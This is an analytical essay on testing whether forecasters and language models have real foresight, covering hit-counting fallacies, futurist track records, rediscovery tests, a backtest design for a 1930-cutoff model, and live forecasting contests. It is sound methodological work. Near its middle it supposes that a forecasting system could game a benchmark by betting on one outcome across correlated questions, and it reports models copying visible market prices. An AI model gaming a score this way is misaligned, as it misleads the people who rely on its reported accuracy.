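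Other authors had written similar stories. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction lists two by the journalist W. T. Stead, who later died on the Titanic. In the first, from 1886, a mail steamer sinks and many people drown because there are too few lifeboats. In the second, from 1892, a ship hits an iceberg. A full count would include every story published before 1912 about a large ship in danger, whether or not anything like it ever happened. It should also allow for disasters that could have happened instead, because if the Titanic had arrived safely and a liner called the Colossus had burned in 1920, people would now be quoting a different novel.

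Nobody seems to have counted that set, and its misses are hard to find because people have little reason to remember them. One exception is Isaac Asimov's short story "Everest", which predicted that nobody would climb the mountain. According to the Big Issue, it came out seven months after Hillary and Tenzing reached the summit, and readers know about the mistake largely because Asimov enjoyed telling people about it.

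### One hit among many attempts

In 1989 the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller described what they called the law of truly large numbers: given enough opportunities, even an outrageous coincidence is likely to happen somewhere. If each of n independent attempts has a probability p of matching some later event, then

chance of at least one hit = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose writers publish 300 speculations about the future, each with a 1% chance of resembling something that happens later. The chance that none does is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the chance of at least one hit is about 95%. It is also about 95% for a thousand samples from a language model, each with a 0.3% chance of a hit. The expected number of hits is three in both cases.

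A looser standard for a match has the same effect as more attempts. Among 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is slightly better than even. If birthdays one day apart also count, 14 people are enough. Someone who accepts any large ship, any collision and any month as a match for the Titan has raised p many times over without noticing.

We can also calculate how much a reported hit should change anyone's mind. Suppose 0.3% of samples from a model with no foresight resemble a later event, compared with 3% from a model with some foresight.

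| What the user reports | Chance without foresight | Chance with foresight | Odds in favour of foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first sample was a hit | 0.3% | 3% | 10 to 1 |
| At least one of 1,000 samples was a hit | 95% | almost 100% | 1.05 to 1 |
| At least 15 of 1,000 samples were hits | under 1 in a million | 99.9% | over a million to 1 |

The user in the second row may post a paragraph as impressive as the first user's, but it provides almost no evidence. The third row uses the same thousand samples as the second and provides far stronger evidence, because the user counted all the hits instead of posting only the best one.

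### Grading a whole record

Some researchers have done this kind of counting for people who wrote about the future. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky describes a study of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. He wanted writers who had thought about technology but had not become famous for being right. The research group Arb did the study and excluded the writers' fiction.

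The team gathered 475 files, about a third of the three men's non-fiction, and pulled out every prediction it could find about technology and its effects. Graders marked each one correct, incorrect or ambiguous. They also gave it a difficulty from 1, for something generally known at the time, to 5, for a prescient guess with no trend behind it. Most of the predictions had no date, so the team usually gave them the average horizon of the same author's dated ones. These are the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead:

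| Author | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Hit rate | Hit rate, difficulty 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% (1 of 17) |

The hit rates leave out the ambiguous predictions. If those count as misses, the three fall to 35%, 40% and 28%.

Karnofsky thinks Asimov did impressively well, because predictions such as phone screens for reading documents were not obvious in 1964. He calls the overall record "fine" but admits there is no benchmark.

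The difficulty ratings were meant to help with this, but hindsight may have biased them. Asimov and Clarke had higher hit rates on difficult predictions than on all their predictions together, although harder predictions should fail more often. This may be luck, since there were so few difficult predictions. It could also be that graders who knew the outcomes gave correct predictions higher difficulty ratings than equally bold wrong ones because the correct ones seemed more prescient.

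The choice of authors may also be somewhat biased. One reader of the study objected that science fiction writers whose imagined futures aged badly may have dropped out of the canon, so that the "Big Three" were partly selected for being right.

Professional futurists had a similar hit rate in Richard Albright's 2002 study of *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations as very likely by the end of the century. According to Karnofsky, about 45% of the forecasts were accurate. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser took Kahn and Wiener to mean a probability of 90 to 95%, and concluded that they were grossly overconfident. Karnofsky replies that overconfident forecasters can still make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right. Both can be correct, because Muehlhauser is talking about calibration and Karnofsky is closer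 to talking about discrimination. The list can't be used to measure discrimination, since every item on it carried the same label.

### When graders disagree

Luu, a software engineer who writes about technology, reached a much harsher verdict. He took his futurists from a Wikipedia list to avoid choosing them by their track records, and graded the predictions that were specific enough. Patrick Dixon got 10% right, Ray Kurzweil 7% and Michio Kaku 3%. Several others, including Alvin Toffler and John Naisbitt, were too vague to grade.

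Kurzweil's measured accuracy depends heavily on the grader. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had written that 127 of Kurzweil's 147 predictions were correct or essentially correct, or 86%, compared with Luu's 7% for the same list. Two other projects that Karnofsky describes graded predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. About as many of the predictions for 2009 were true as false, counting the weakly true and weakly false. Among the predictions for 2019, false ones outnumbered true ones by almost three to one.

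Luu describes two tricks that give futurists a reputation for foresight. They make vague predictions and take credit for anything similar, or they make a great many and count only the successes. Someone who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% right can still advertise 20 correct ones. Admirers can do the same on a futurist's behalf. Some say that the designer Buckminster Fuller predicted Bitcoin, because he expected an energy-based system for accounting for wealth, and mining bitcoins uses energy. Luu checked the interview in which Fuller described this system and found that it isn't close to Bitcoin.

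A high hit rate doesn't prove foresight. The economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his settled bets, though he only narrowly won a 2008 bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, since Britain left a month after the deadline. Luu thinks Caplan wins mostly by taking the safe side when other people say something rash. Scoring probabilities against a baseline corrects for this by giving safe predictions little credit. Luu also chose his more accurate predictors from memory, and he warns that this may have biased his comparison of them with the futurists.

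Heinlein's predictions for the year 2000 have caused similar arguments. A critic called Rye judged them laughably inaccurate in 1997. The novelist John C. Wright regraded the list in *Robert Heinlein’s famous predictions* and found them, on the whole, "both bold and accurate". Heinlein predicted that a giant radar net with an electronic brain would control all aircraft. The Big Three study first marked this correct, apparently because autopilots exist. When a reader complained, the data collector agreed to change the grade to ambiguous, but the reader still thought it was a plain miss. Arb could settle disputes like this publicly because it had published every graded prediction and paid people for finding errors.

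Even the number of predictions depends on who counts them. Spicer, in *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, had language models extract predictions from an article that Asimov wrote for the *Toronto Star*. GPT-4o found from 6 to 17, depending on the run, even with settings that should make its output repeatable. A later model, o1, found between 12 and 17. In a representative run, ten predictions matched ones in the original study, and seven of the ten got the same score. A hit rate can therefore change a lot even when readers agree on every outcome, because one reader may count four predictions in a paragraph where another counts one.

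### Starting from the outcome

*Science Fiction Predictions of AI* (Yu, November 2026) ranked famous stories by how well they fit the way AI turned out. It gave each story up to 5 points for each of fifteen features of AI's history, such as human feedback, uneven competence and the economics of selling the product. Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* came first with an overall score of 65, largely for its account of the work of teaching and maintaining digital creatures.

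The ranking is good criticism, and Yu doesn't present it as a test of foresight. He agrees with Ursula Le Guin that science fiction describes rather than predicts. The Big Three study collected an author's predictions and then checked what happened, whereas Yu started with what happened and looked for it in the stories. A story gains points for each feature of real AI, so the features that never came true affect its score much less.

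Heinlein's results differ greatly between the two methods. He had the worst record of the Big Three, but his 1966 novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* is fourth in Yu's ranking. Yu was especially struck by a scene in which two people rate jokes so that a computer can learn what is funny, because modern chatbots also learn from human ratings. The resemblance is real, but in the same novel the computer becomes conscious because its owners have connected enough hardware to it.

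To find out how much of a score comes from the method, someone could grade the same stories against an invented history, such as one in which engineers built AI by scanning human brains. If the average score stayed about the same, the high scores would mostly reflect how many ideas the stories contain. Yu did report one clear miss for the whole genre, as he found no work from before 2017 that clearly describes the attention mechanism behind current language models, or the progression within a few years from popular chatbots to agents that make mathematical discoveries.

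### Rediscovering relativity

Tests of invention have an exact target, so they might seem to avoid these problems. Demis Hassabis proposed one in which a model trained up to 1911 has to arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Nobody would mistake a vague paragraph about gravity for Einstein's field equations.

The choice of 1911 matters, however, because Einstein had already published some of the ideas behind general relativity. He introduced special relativity in 1905, argued in 1907 that gravity and acceleration have equivalent effects, and used this in 1911 to calculate how much the Sun bends starlight. If those papers are in the training text, a model that mentions the equivalence is only repeating them. It would still have to find the equations of general relativity, which took Einstein years and several wrong turns.

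Five researchers published a more detailed plan, the "Einstein Test", in May 2026. A committee secretly picks a historical breakthrough and assembles the knowledge that came before it. The testers give the AI system an unsolved problem of the time, such as the behaviour of light that led to special relativity. If the system requests an experiment that scientists of the period could have done, the testers supply the result. The run ends when the system submits an answer or gives up. The system passes only if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical one or better.

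Some of these rules would prevent the usual practice of selecting only the hits. The system has to commit to an answer, so a wrong theory counts as a failure rather than as one of many interesting ideas. The proposal doesn't specify how many breakthroughs a system should be tested on or how much time it gets. The number matters because one success in fifty attempts would mean something different from one success in a single attempt.

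The testers also choose what to tell the system, so hindsight can enter as it did in the briefings for Ghosh's simulated company, a danger that the test's designers recognize. In the mid-nineteenth century, for instance, Uranus and Mercury were not moving as Newton's theory predicted. The explanation for Uranus was another planet, Neptune, which astronomers found in 1846. They looked for another planet to explain Mercury's motion too, but the explanation turned out to be general relativity. A prompt that gives a model the figures for Mercury and asks what is wrong with Newton's theory reveals that the theory is at fault, which was the hardest part to work out at the time.

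### GPT-1900

Michael Hla has tried something similar with GPT-1900. The main description is *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, which he posted under the account name mhla. The base model was trained first on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, then on a collection of physics texts, and then on example conversations. The fourth and last stage was reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model's better answers so that it produces more like them.

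The prompts in that last stage give the model observations that contradict the physics of its time, including the photoelectric effect (light knocking electrons out of metal), the spectrum of light from hot objects, and radioactive decay. The model has to reason about why nineteenth-century physics can't explain them. Hla reports a physics score of 0.58 for version 6 but doesn't give the maximum score or a comparison model's score. Hla names version 11 as the best performer.

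The training data may have supplied some of the answers. According to mhla's *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, the base model for the physics reasoning models was trained on physics texts from up to 1905. Max Planck explained the spectrum of hot objects in 1900 by assuming that energy comes in fixed amounts. Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy explained radioactivity in 1902 and 1903 as one element turning into another. So by 1905, two of the three puzzles had published solutions, and only the photoelectric effect remained for Einstein to explain. A search of the English texts that Hla used could show whether they included those solutions.

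Hla has also built a version that avoids this problem. The models in *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* use only physics from before 1900 at every stage. The training text for a sister model, *GPT-1905*, stops just before Einstein's 1905 papers and, according to the model's description, covers Planck's early work. Testing both on the same puzzles would show roughly how much the extra years help, though GPT-1905 also had nearly twice as much training text (about 40 billion tokens).

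The choice of puzzles also helps the model. If physicists in 1900 had 64 unexplained observations and the experimenter picks the one that led to quantum theory, that choice gives the model up to 6 bits of information. The prompts also include the fact that the old theory has failed, and the model is rewarded for explaining why. After that training, it might answer that classical physics is broken whatever it reads. Including some false alarms would be an easy way to check for this. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, and dozens of scientists thought they had seen it, until others showed that it didn't exist. A model with real insight should be more sceptical of N-rays than of the photoelectric effect, rather than announcing a crisis in physics in both cases.

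Selection may also have inflated the reported score, because Hla took version 6 from step 385 of its training, where its test score peaked. If the true score were 0.50 throughout and each measurement had a typical error of 0.05, the best of 20 independent measurements would average about 0.59. Hla may have had fewer checkpoints or smaller errors, but testing the chosen checkpoint on new puzzles would remove the doubt. Hla also made many attempts, and the public list of models by mhla includes a long series of drafts with different conversations and rewards. Hla deserves credit for making them public, because most experimenters show only the version that worked.

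### What a rediscovery would still show

Rediscovery tests are still useful, because an exact match is very unlikely to arise by chance even over many samples, whereas a vague one is likely to. If a model without any understanding had one chance in a trillion of writing down the field equations, a thousand samples would give it one chance in a billion. A single success would be overwhelming evidence of ability, provided that the equations hadn't leaked into the training text or the prompt.

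Hints also matter less when every model gets the same ones. If two models with the same cutoff get the same ten puzzles and one solves eight while the other solves two, the experimenter's choice of puzzles doesn't explain the difference. Failures are informative too, because a model that can't find special relativity even when pointed to the right experiment is unlikely to find it alone. And many physicists knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for decades without finding general relativity, so a hint isn't always enough to produce the discovery.

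But even a perfect result would be evidence about a model's reasoning, not its ability to forecast events. General relativity was already true in 1911, and astronomers had measured how far Mercury's orbit departed from Newtonian predictions, so a model could check its equations against a known number. In 1930 nobody had a comparable figure for checking a forecast of war in 1939.

### Comparing hits with what chance would produce

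For free-text predictions of events, a researcher has to find out how many matches a model would get without any foresight. The first step is to publish every sample, prompt, temperature setting and model version, including the ones that produced nothing interesting. The researcher also has to write the rule for what counts as a match before sampling. For Robertson's novel, a fair rule written in 1898 might have been "a passenger liner sinks after hitting an iceberg, with more than 1,000 deaths, by 1915", without the ship's name. Blind graders, like those who had to pick a town's true history from four, can then apply the rule.

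Another control is to compare the predictions with the wrong decade. The researcher asks a model with a 1930 cutoff for 200 short predictions about the 1930s and removes all dates. Graders who don't know which decade the predictions are for check them against lists of events from several decades. The lists need to be equally long and cover the same mix of topics. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

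| Events from | Predictions with a match, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| 1870s | 31 |
| 1920s | 66 |
| 1930s | 60 |
| 1950s | 52 |

The 200 predictions produce 60 matches with events from the 1930s and 52 with events from the 1950s. Most of the 60 therefore come from statements loose enough to fit many decades, such as "a government will fall over its finances". Chance could easily produce the difference of eight. The predictions match the 1920s slightly better than the 1930s, which suggests that the model is describing the world it has read about as if it were the future.

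The model shows foresight only if its predictions match the right decade clearly better than the decades on both sides. The test should also run the other way, with predictions for the 1950s checked against events of the 1930s, in case one decade's list is easier to match. Some pairs of decades make poor controls. For example, a prediction of a great European war fits the 1910s as well as the 1940s, so a grader following the rule correctly would count it for either decade.

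The last comparison is with people who wrote at the time. In *The Shape of Things to Come*, published in 1933, H. G. Wells described a war between Germany and Poland that begins over Danzig in January 1940. The real war began four months earlier. If a vintage model with a 1933 cutoff wrote the Danzig passage, the passage would quickly become famous. But in Wells's book, the two armies also prove evenly matched, the war lasts about ten years, and an organization of airmen eventually takes over the world.

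But many writers of the period worried about the German-Polish border, and a model trained on their books should repeat that worry. A researcher can extract predictions from those books under the same rule used for the model's, mix the two sets, and have graders score them without knowing which source each came from. If the model does no better than the writers, its hits could come entirely from opinions in its training data.

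## Designing a valid test of forecasting ability

Asking a model for probabilities avoids most arguments about whether a prediction matches the outcome. But the researcher still knows what happened, so in a good backtest the researcher settles every choice that could favour the model before anyone sees its answers.

### The procedure

1. Freeze the model. The researcher records the weights, the prompt and every setting, and changes nothing afterward, because adjusting a prompt after seeing the scores fits it to the outcomes. Training on outcomes has a similar effect. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model trained on a series of past events carries information about the earlier ones into its forecasts of the later ones.
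2. Draw the questions by rule from sources dated before the cutoff. Otherwise later fame decides which questions make the list.
3. Include outcomes that did not occur. Without them, a forecaster who always answers 100% gets a perfect score.
4. Fix the wording and the settlement rules. A researcher who leaves them open can later pick the reading that suits the model.
5. Register the analysis. A dated public copy of the plan stops the researcher from making a dozen comparisons and reporting the best one. Even if there are no real differences, twelve independent comparisons have a 46% chance of producing at least one result that is significant at the 5% level.
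6. Collect the probabilities. The model answers each question in a fresh session, because one question can give hints about another. The researcher keeps every answer, including the unusable ones.
7. Settle the questions blind. The people who decide what happened may know the history, but they must not see the forecasts, or they may decide borderline cases in the model's favour.
8. Score every question with a proper scoring rule. Paleka and colleagues recommend at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration, because each has its own weaknesses.
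9. Compare the scores with baselines. The blogger Alexander, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, notes that even a perfect hit rate is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise tomorrow.

Leakage checks come before all of this, since there is little point in testing a model that fails them.

### A test for a model with a 1930 cutoff

Suppose the model talkie has to forecast from 31 December 1930. The researcher picks four newspapers, say from London, New York, Bombay and Sydney, and draws 200 issues at random from the second half of 1930. Two readers take the first four disputes reported in each issue, counting something as a dispute if a named party wants something specific and a named opponent resists it. After removing duplicates, the readers might have 620 disputes.

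Most of these disputes will be obscure, such as a dockers' wage claim or a quarrel over a railway concession. This helps because the readers probably don't know how the disputes ended, and any later text that slipped into talkie's training data is less likely to mention them.

Every question has the form "Will [party] get what it wants before the end of [year]?" Every dispute gets the same three deadlines, 1931, 1935 and 1950, for horizons of 1, 5 and 20 years, so nobody can single out 1939. Five well-known disputes of the time show how this works.

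| Question | Before the end of 1931 | Before the end of 1935 | Before the end of 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Spain become a republic? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Will the United States repeal Prohibition? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Will India become a self-governing dominion? | No | No | Yes |
| Will Germany take back the Polish Corridor? | No | No | Yes |
| Will a Channel tunnel open? | No | No | No |

These five would make a bad sample because someone who knew the history chose them, but they show why the wording matters. Germany took the Polish Corridor in 1939 and lost it in 1945, so the answer is yes for "before the end of 1950" but would be no for "at the end of 1950". The rule for India has to specify whether a dominion without the territory of Pakistan counts.

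An event that happens by one deadline has also happened by every later one, so a forecaster's probability should never fall as the deadline gets later. If talkie's probability often falls, it has not understood the questions. A coin toss also decides which questions ask whether the party will fail to get what it wants, so a model gains nothing from a tendency to answer "yes".

The forecasts come from talkie's probabilities for "yes" and "no", averaged over three wordings chosen in advance. As a check, talkie's modern twin gets the same prompts. The twin's training data covers the famous outcomes, so if it gets those wrong too, the prompts are probably too hard for a model of this size, and a poor result from talkie would reveal little about its foresight.

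Talkie's knowledge of the New Deal makes some questions suspect, including the one about Prohibition, which ended in 1933. The registered plan should list such topics, and the researcher should report results with and without the questions about them.

Two historians settle each question separately, using newspapers and official records, and a third decides where they disagree. Settling the questions would be most of the work in running the test. Automatic settlement takes less work, but Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1 to 5% for a system that settles modern questions by searching the web, and a forgotten wage claim from 1930 would probably be harder to settle.

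### Four rivals

To get a base rate, the researcher applies the same rule to newspapers from 1890, 1900 and 1910 and counts how often the parties got what they wanted within 1, 5 and 20 years. The 20-year deadline for the disputes of 1910 is the end of 1930, so the count uses nothing from after the cutoff.

Simple extrapolation assumes that recent conditions continue. If 6% of open demands succeeded in 1930, the forecast chance that an open demand succeeds within t years is 1 − 0.94ᵗ, which is 6% for one year, 27% for five and 71% for twenty. The twenty-year figure is probably much too high, because people drop their demands and the easy ones succeed first. Extrapolation should therefore be a stronger baseline at one year than at twenty.

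Forecasts printed at the time come from editorials, columnists and betting odds. Most contain no numbers, so coders who don't know the outcomes convert phrases such as "almost certain" into probabilities, using a table the researcher fixed in advance. Many disputes will have no printed forecast, so this comparison will exclude them.

Talkie's training data may include some of these forecasts. Paleka and colleagues say modern benchmarks have the same problem, because models can often find the human forecasts they are compared with. They propose measuring how much a system improves on the human crowd's forecasts, so that it gets no credit for copying them. By that standard, talkie has to forecast better than the columnists of 1930.

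The last comparison is with a smaller vintage model that has the same training text and cutoff. The cutoff matters even if neither model knows any outcomes. In its backtests of modern models, FutureSearch could not rule out that a model with a later cutoff benefited from knowing recent news better, which can make its research more targeted. A 1930 model would have a similar advantage over a 1913 one. If talkie beats the smaller model but neither beats the base rate, size helps, but not yet enough to make the forecasts useful.

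Four rivals and three horizons make twelve comparisons. The plan should name one of them as the main test, for example, talkie against the base rate at five years.

### How many questions it takes

Both forecasters answer the same questions, so the researcher can subtract one Brier score from the other on each question and average the differences. The number of independent questions required is

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / δ)²

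where δ is the true average difference and σ is the standard deviation of the paired differences. The 1.96 sets a two-sided significance level of 5%. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which means that a real difference of size δ has an 80% chance of giving a significant result. For a difference of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.15,

n = (2.80 × 0.15 / 0.02)² = 441

or about 440 questions. Detecting a difference of 0.01 would take four times as many, and detecting a difference of 0.05 would take only 71.

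ForecastBench, a live benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reports that in an earlier round the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, about 0.02 worse than the superforecasters. A difference of 0.02 is therefore worth detecting, since it can separate the best model from the best human forecasters.

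The standard deviation depends on how much the two forecasters disagree. If they give an event the probabilities q₁ and q₂ and its true chance is p, the difference between their Brier scores has a standard deviation of

2 |q₁ − q₂| √(p(1 − p))

Suppose one forecaster always gives the correct probability and another is always 15 percentage points off. The second forecaster's Brier score will be worse by an average of 0.15², or 0.0225. For events with a 30% chance, the difference between their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.14, so it would take roughly 300 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. A test with a few dozen questions is therefore too small to reliably distinguish an excellent forecaster from a mediocre one.

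### One war, many questions

The hard part is finding independent questions. The slump affected strikes, tariffs, war debts and elections in 1931, and the Second World War affected a large share of the 20-year questions. Suppose talkie gives a higher probability than the base rate to every outcome that a European war would make more likely. When the war comes, talkie beats the base rate on a hundred questions only because it was right about the war.

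Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. If the questions fall into groups of m, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of questions is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 620 disputes in groups of five and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.4 and the effective number is 443. This is just enough for the test, which is why it requires 620 disputes rather than 440.

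If a war links all 620 disputes, even a correlation of 0.02 between them reduces the effective number to 46. Collecting more disputes would hardly help, because at that correlation the effective number cannot exceed 1/0.02, or 50. With 50 independent questions, the smallest difference the test could reliably detect is about 0.06, three times the target. The correlation should be weaker among the one-year forecasts than among the 20-year ones, because fewer of them depend on the same large event. The researcher also has to analyse the three horizons separately, because forecasts about the same dispute are not independent tests.

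A test can also reward gambling when the outcomes of its questions are correlated. Paleka and colleagues describe a system forecasting 2025 events from September 2024, before the American presidential election. An honest forecaster would estimate each probability under both possible winners and average the two estimates. A system that assumed one winner would have a good chance of an outstanding score.

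Suppose an election is a toss-up and 100 questions all resolve "yes" if the Republicans win and "no" if they lose. A calibrated model answers 50% every time and gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. An overconfident model answers 90% every time and scores 0.01 if the Republicans win and 0.81 if they lose, an average of 0.41. The overconfident model is a much worse forecaster but gets the better score half the time. If a ranking includes many models with different biases, one of them is likely to have favored the actual outcome by chance, so the top model's score probably overstates its ability.

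Human forecasters do this on purpose. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a forecasting contest about 2022, who set out "to maximize my probability of winning" rather than to get each answer right. They leave open whether current language models behave this way.

Their remedy is to use several test periods that don't overlap, so that any one election or war affects only one of them. For vintage models, that would mean training separate models with cutoffs in, say, 1890, 1910 and 1930. In *Vintage Large Language Models*, Evans suggests reducing the training needed by training in date order and splitting the run at each cutoff. One copy gets no text from later years, and the other continues with it. Evans accepts that the resulting models might be slightly worse. Three periods are still a small sample of history, but a model that expects war regardless of the evidence would have to be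 lucky in all three to score well.

### Whether a good score carries over

A high score on one set of questions may not predict a high score on another. Paleka and colleagues note that questions on Polymarket, a betting site, lean heavily towards cryptocurrency prices and sport, while Manifold, a prediction site, has many personal ones, such as whether the person asking will go to the gym. Disputes from English-language newspapers are also a biased sample, and would reveal little about how well a model anticipates inventions or diseases, which often begin without any dispute.

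The average Brier score can also hide skill on the questions people care about most. In one of Paleka and colleagues' examples, half the questions are toss-ups and half are about rare events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the toss-ups scores 0.125. A forecaster who knows nothing about the rare events but scores 0.15 instead of 0.25 on the toss-ups gets a better overall score of about 0.1. In the 1930 test, outbreaks of war could be the rare events and by-elections the toss-ups, so the researcher should report a separate score for each type.

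Paleka and colleagues argue that nobody can tell from the scores alone whether such flaws inflated a published result or changed the ranking of models. They do not claim to have shown that any result was inflated. Some flaws may affect all models about equally and leave the ranking intact.

### Replaying prediction markets

Nobody appears to have published a test like this for a vintage model. The closest tests use modern models and recent events.

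*Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026), one of the most careful tests, replays Polymarket bets after they have settled. It uses an archive of 18.3 million public Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026. The forecast date for each market is the day before it closed, or the last day of the archive if that came first. A model can search only posts written before that date. Because the archive is frozen, new models can take the same test. The market's price on the forecast date provides a human forecast for comparison.

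They tested nine open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on 216 markets. All nine were released before the test period began, so their training data could not have included the outcomes. Searching the archive improved the Brier scores of eight models, and the best, Qwen3-32B, improved from 0.234 to 0.179. This is more encouraging than El Lahib and colleagues' finding that clean pages barely helped, but the models were weak. Even with the archive, three of the nine did worse than a constant forecast of 50%.

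Searching the archive helped most with sports and awards, which people on Reddit discuss in detail beforehand. It hurt forecasts most in entertainment, where nearly all the markets were about whether a particular song would reach number one on the Billboard chart that week. Most songs don't, and models without the archive usually got these right by staying near the base rate. Models with the archive found fans' excited posts and treated them as evidence. A vintage model that reads the newspapers of 1931 before forecasting could make the same mistake by treating war scares as evidence.

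The choice of markets makes the average improvement hard to generalize. Before the test, an automated judge with access to the outcomes rated how strongly earlier posts supported them, and Ye and colleagues kept only markets with a strong rating. This favours questions on which searching helps.

The researchers also used the outcomes to balance the answers. In the full pool, 83% of the markets resolved "no", but in the test only 110 of the 216 did. This changed the base rate, so a forecaster who gave every market a 17% chance of "yes" would score 0.14 on the full pool and 0.35 on the test. In the 1930 design, reversing the wording of randomly chosen questions gives a mix of "yes" and "no" answers without using the outcomes.

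The main results compare each model with and without the archive, so they don't show whether any model beat the market price. The forecasts were also short-term, with a median of 23 days between the forecast date and the market's close.

### Live contests

In a live test, people and models forecast events that haven't happened yet. This avoids most of the problems of a backtest but introduces others.

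| | Backtest of a vintage model | Live test |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the outcome | May have leaked into the model | Nobody has it yet |
| Who chooses the questions | People who know what happened | People who don't |
| Human rivals | Forecasts that survive in print | Experts who answer the same questions |
| Wait for a 20-year result | None | 20 years |
| Periods available | Several, with a model for each | Only the present |

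Metaculus runs regular seasons in which professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same questions. The bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the season that ended in August, a team of ten professionals scored 0.26 points per question higher than a team of the ten best bots, which is a statistical tie (p = 0.935). A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points.

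| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The points come from a log score. On a yes/no question, they equal 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two teams' probabilities for what happened. A 20-point lead means the professionals typically gave the true outcome 22% more probability than the bots did, and a lead of 0.26 points means 0.3% more.

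Individual professionals still took the top four places in a summer ranking of people and bots. Choosing good bots also mattered, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1. Metaculus picks the team's ten bots by their results on other questions, so luck on the shared questions can't get a bot selected.

The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest, open to anyone. In 2025 a bot from the company Mantic came eighth out of 549, the first time a bot had reached the top ten. De Neufville (2026), who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots held five of the top ten places on 20 August 2026, with one called laertes in the lead. AI systems took the top two places when the contest ended in September, and AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) reported that no AI had won before.

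Winning the Cup is weaker evidence than tying with the professionals. Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025) quotes a press report in which Wilson warned that the 2025 contest had only 60 questions and mostly amateur entrants. With so few questions and so many contestants, whether a person or a bot finishes first depends partly on luck.

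Results on ForecastBench are similar. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41 in a test of equal accuracy, and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values from 0.14 to 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets. However, the human forecasts dated from 2024, so the comparison relied on a statistical extrapolation. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn.

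Systems in this part of ForecastBench can see the market price for each question. By 11 August the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of them had done worse than the price, and that none had clearly beaten it after correcting for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. So a system that copied the price would have finished near the top.

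Models do seem to copy the prices they see. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites the institute's earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a reason to stress this, but the figure comes from the institute, which runs the benchmark. *Not So Fast* also describes a *Financial Times* backtest on American interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market but no better.

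The best AI systems now forecast near-term events about as well as the best people. This makes it more plausible that language models can have foresight, but it is not evidence about talkie, because the leading systems are far larger than any vintage model, search current news, and often combine several models.

### What live tests can't show

The biggest gap in current tests is long-range forecasting. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that only a fraction of the benchmark's questions have settled, and that these tend to have the shortest horizons. Metaculus's spring season began in January, and all its questions had settled by the end of May. A 20-year test that started today would end in 2046, long after people had stopped using the models it tested.

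Accuracy on short-term forecasts is a poor guide to accuracy on long-term ones, because the two tasks rely on different information. Polls, prices and published schedules help a great deal with a question about next month but little with one about 2046, which depends more on slow changes and on events nobody has thought of yet. A system could match the best professionals when forecasting one month ahead and do no better than the base rate when forecasting 20 years ahead.

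Conditional questions are also hard to test because, like what-if questions about history, they have no complete answer to check a forecast against, even in a backtest. An example is how a Democratic win would change the chance of a stock market crash. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which discusses this example, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions, and asks how quickly this success fades on other kinds.

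Jutarnji list's *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), a Croatian version of an article in *The Economist*, raises the question of whether there are limits to prediction that neither people nor AI can pass. Vintage models could provide some evidence on this within a few years. If larger and larger models with a 1930 cutoff kept getting better at forecasting one year ahead but did no better than the base rate at 20 years, that would suggest a limit in the world rather than in the models. A failure at 20 years by today's vintage models alone could just as easily mean that they are too weak.
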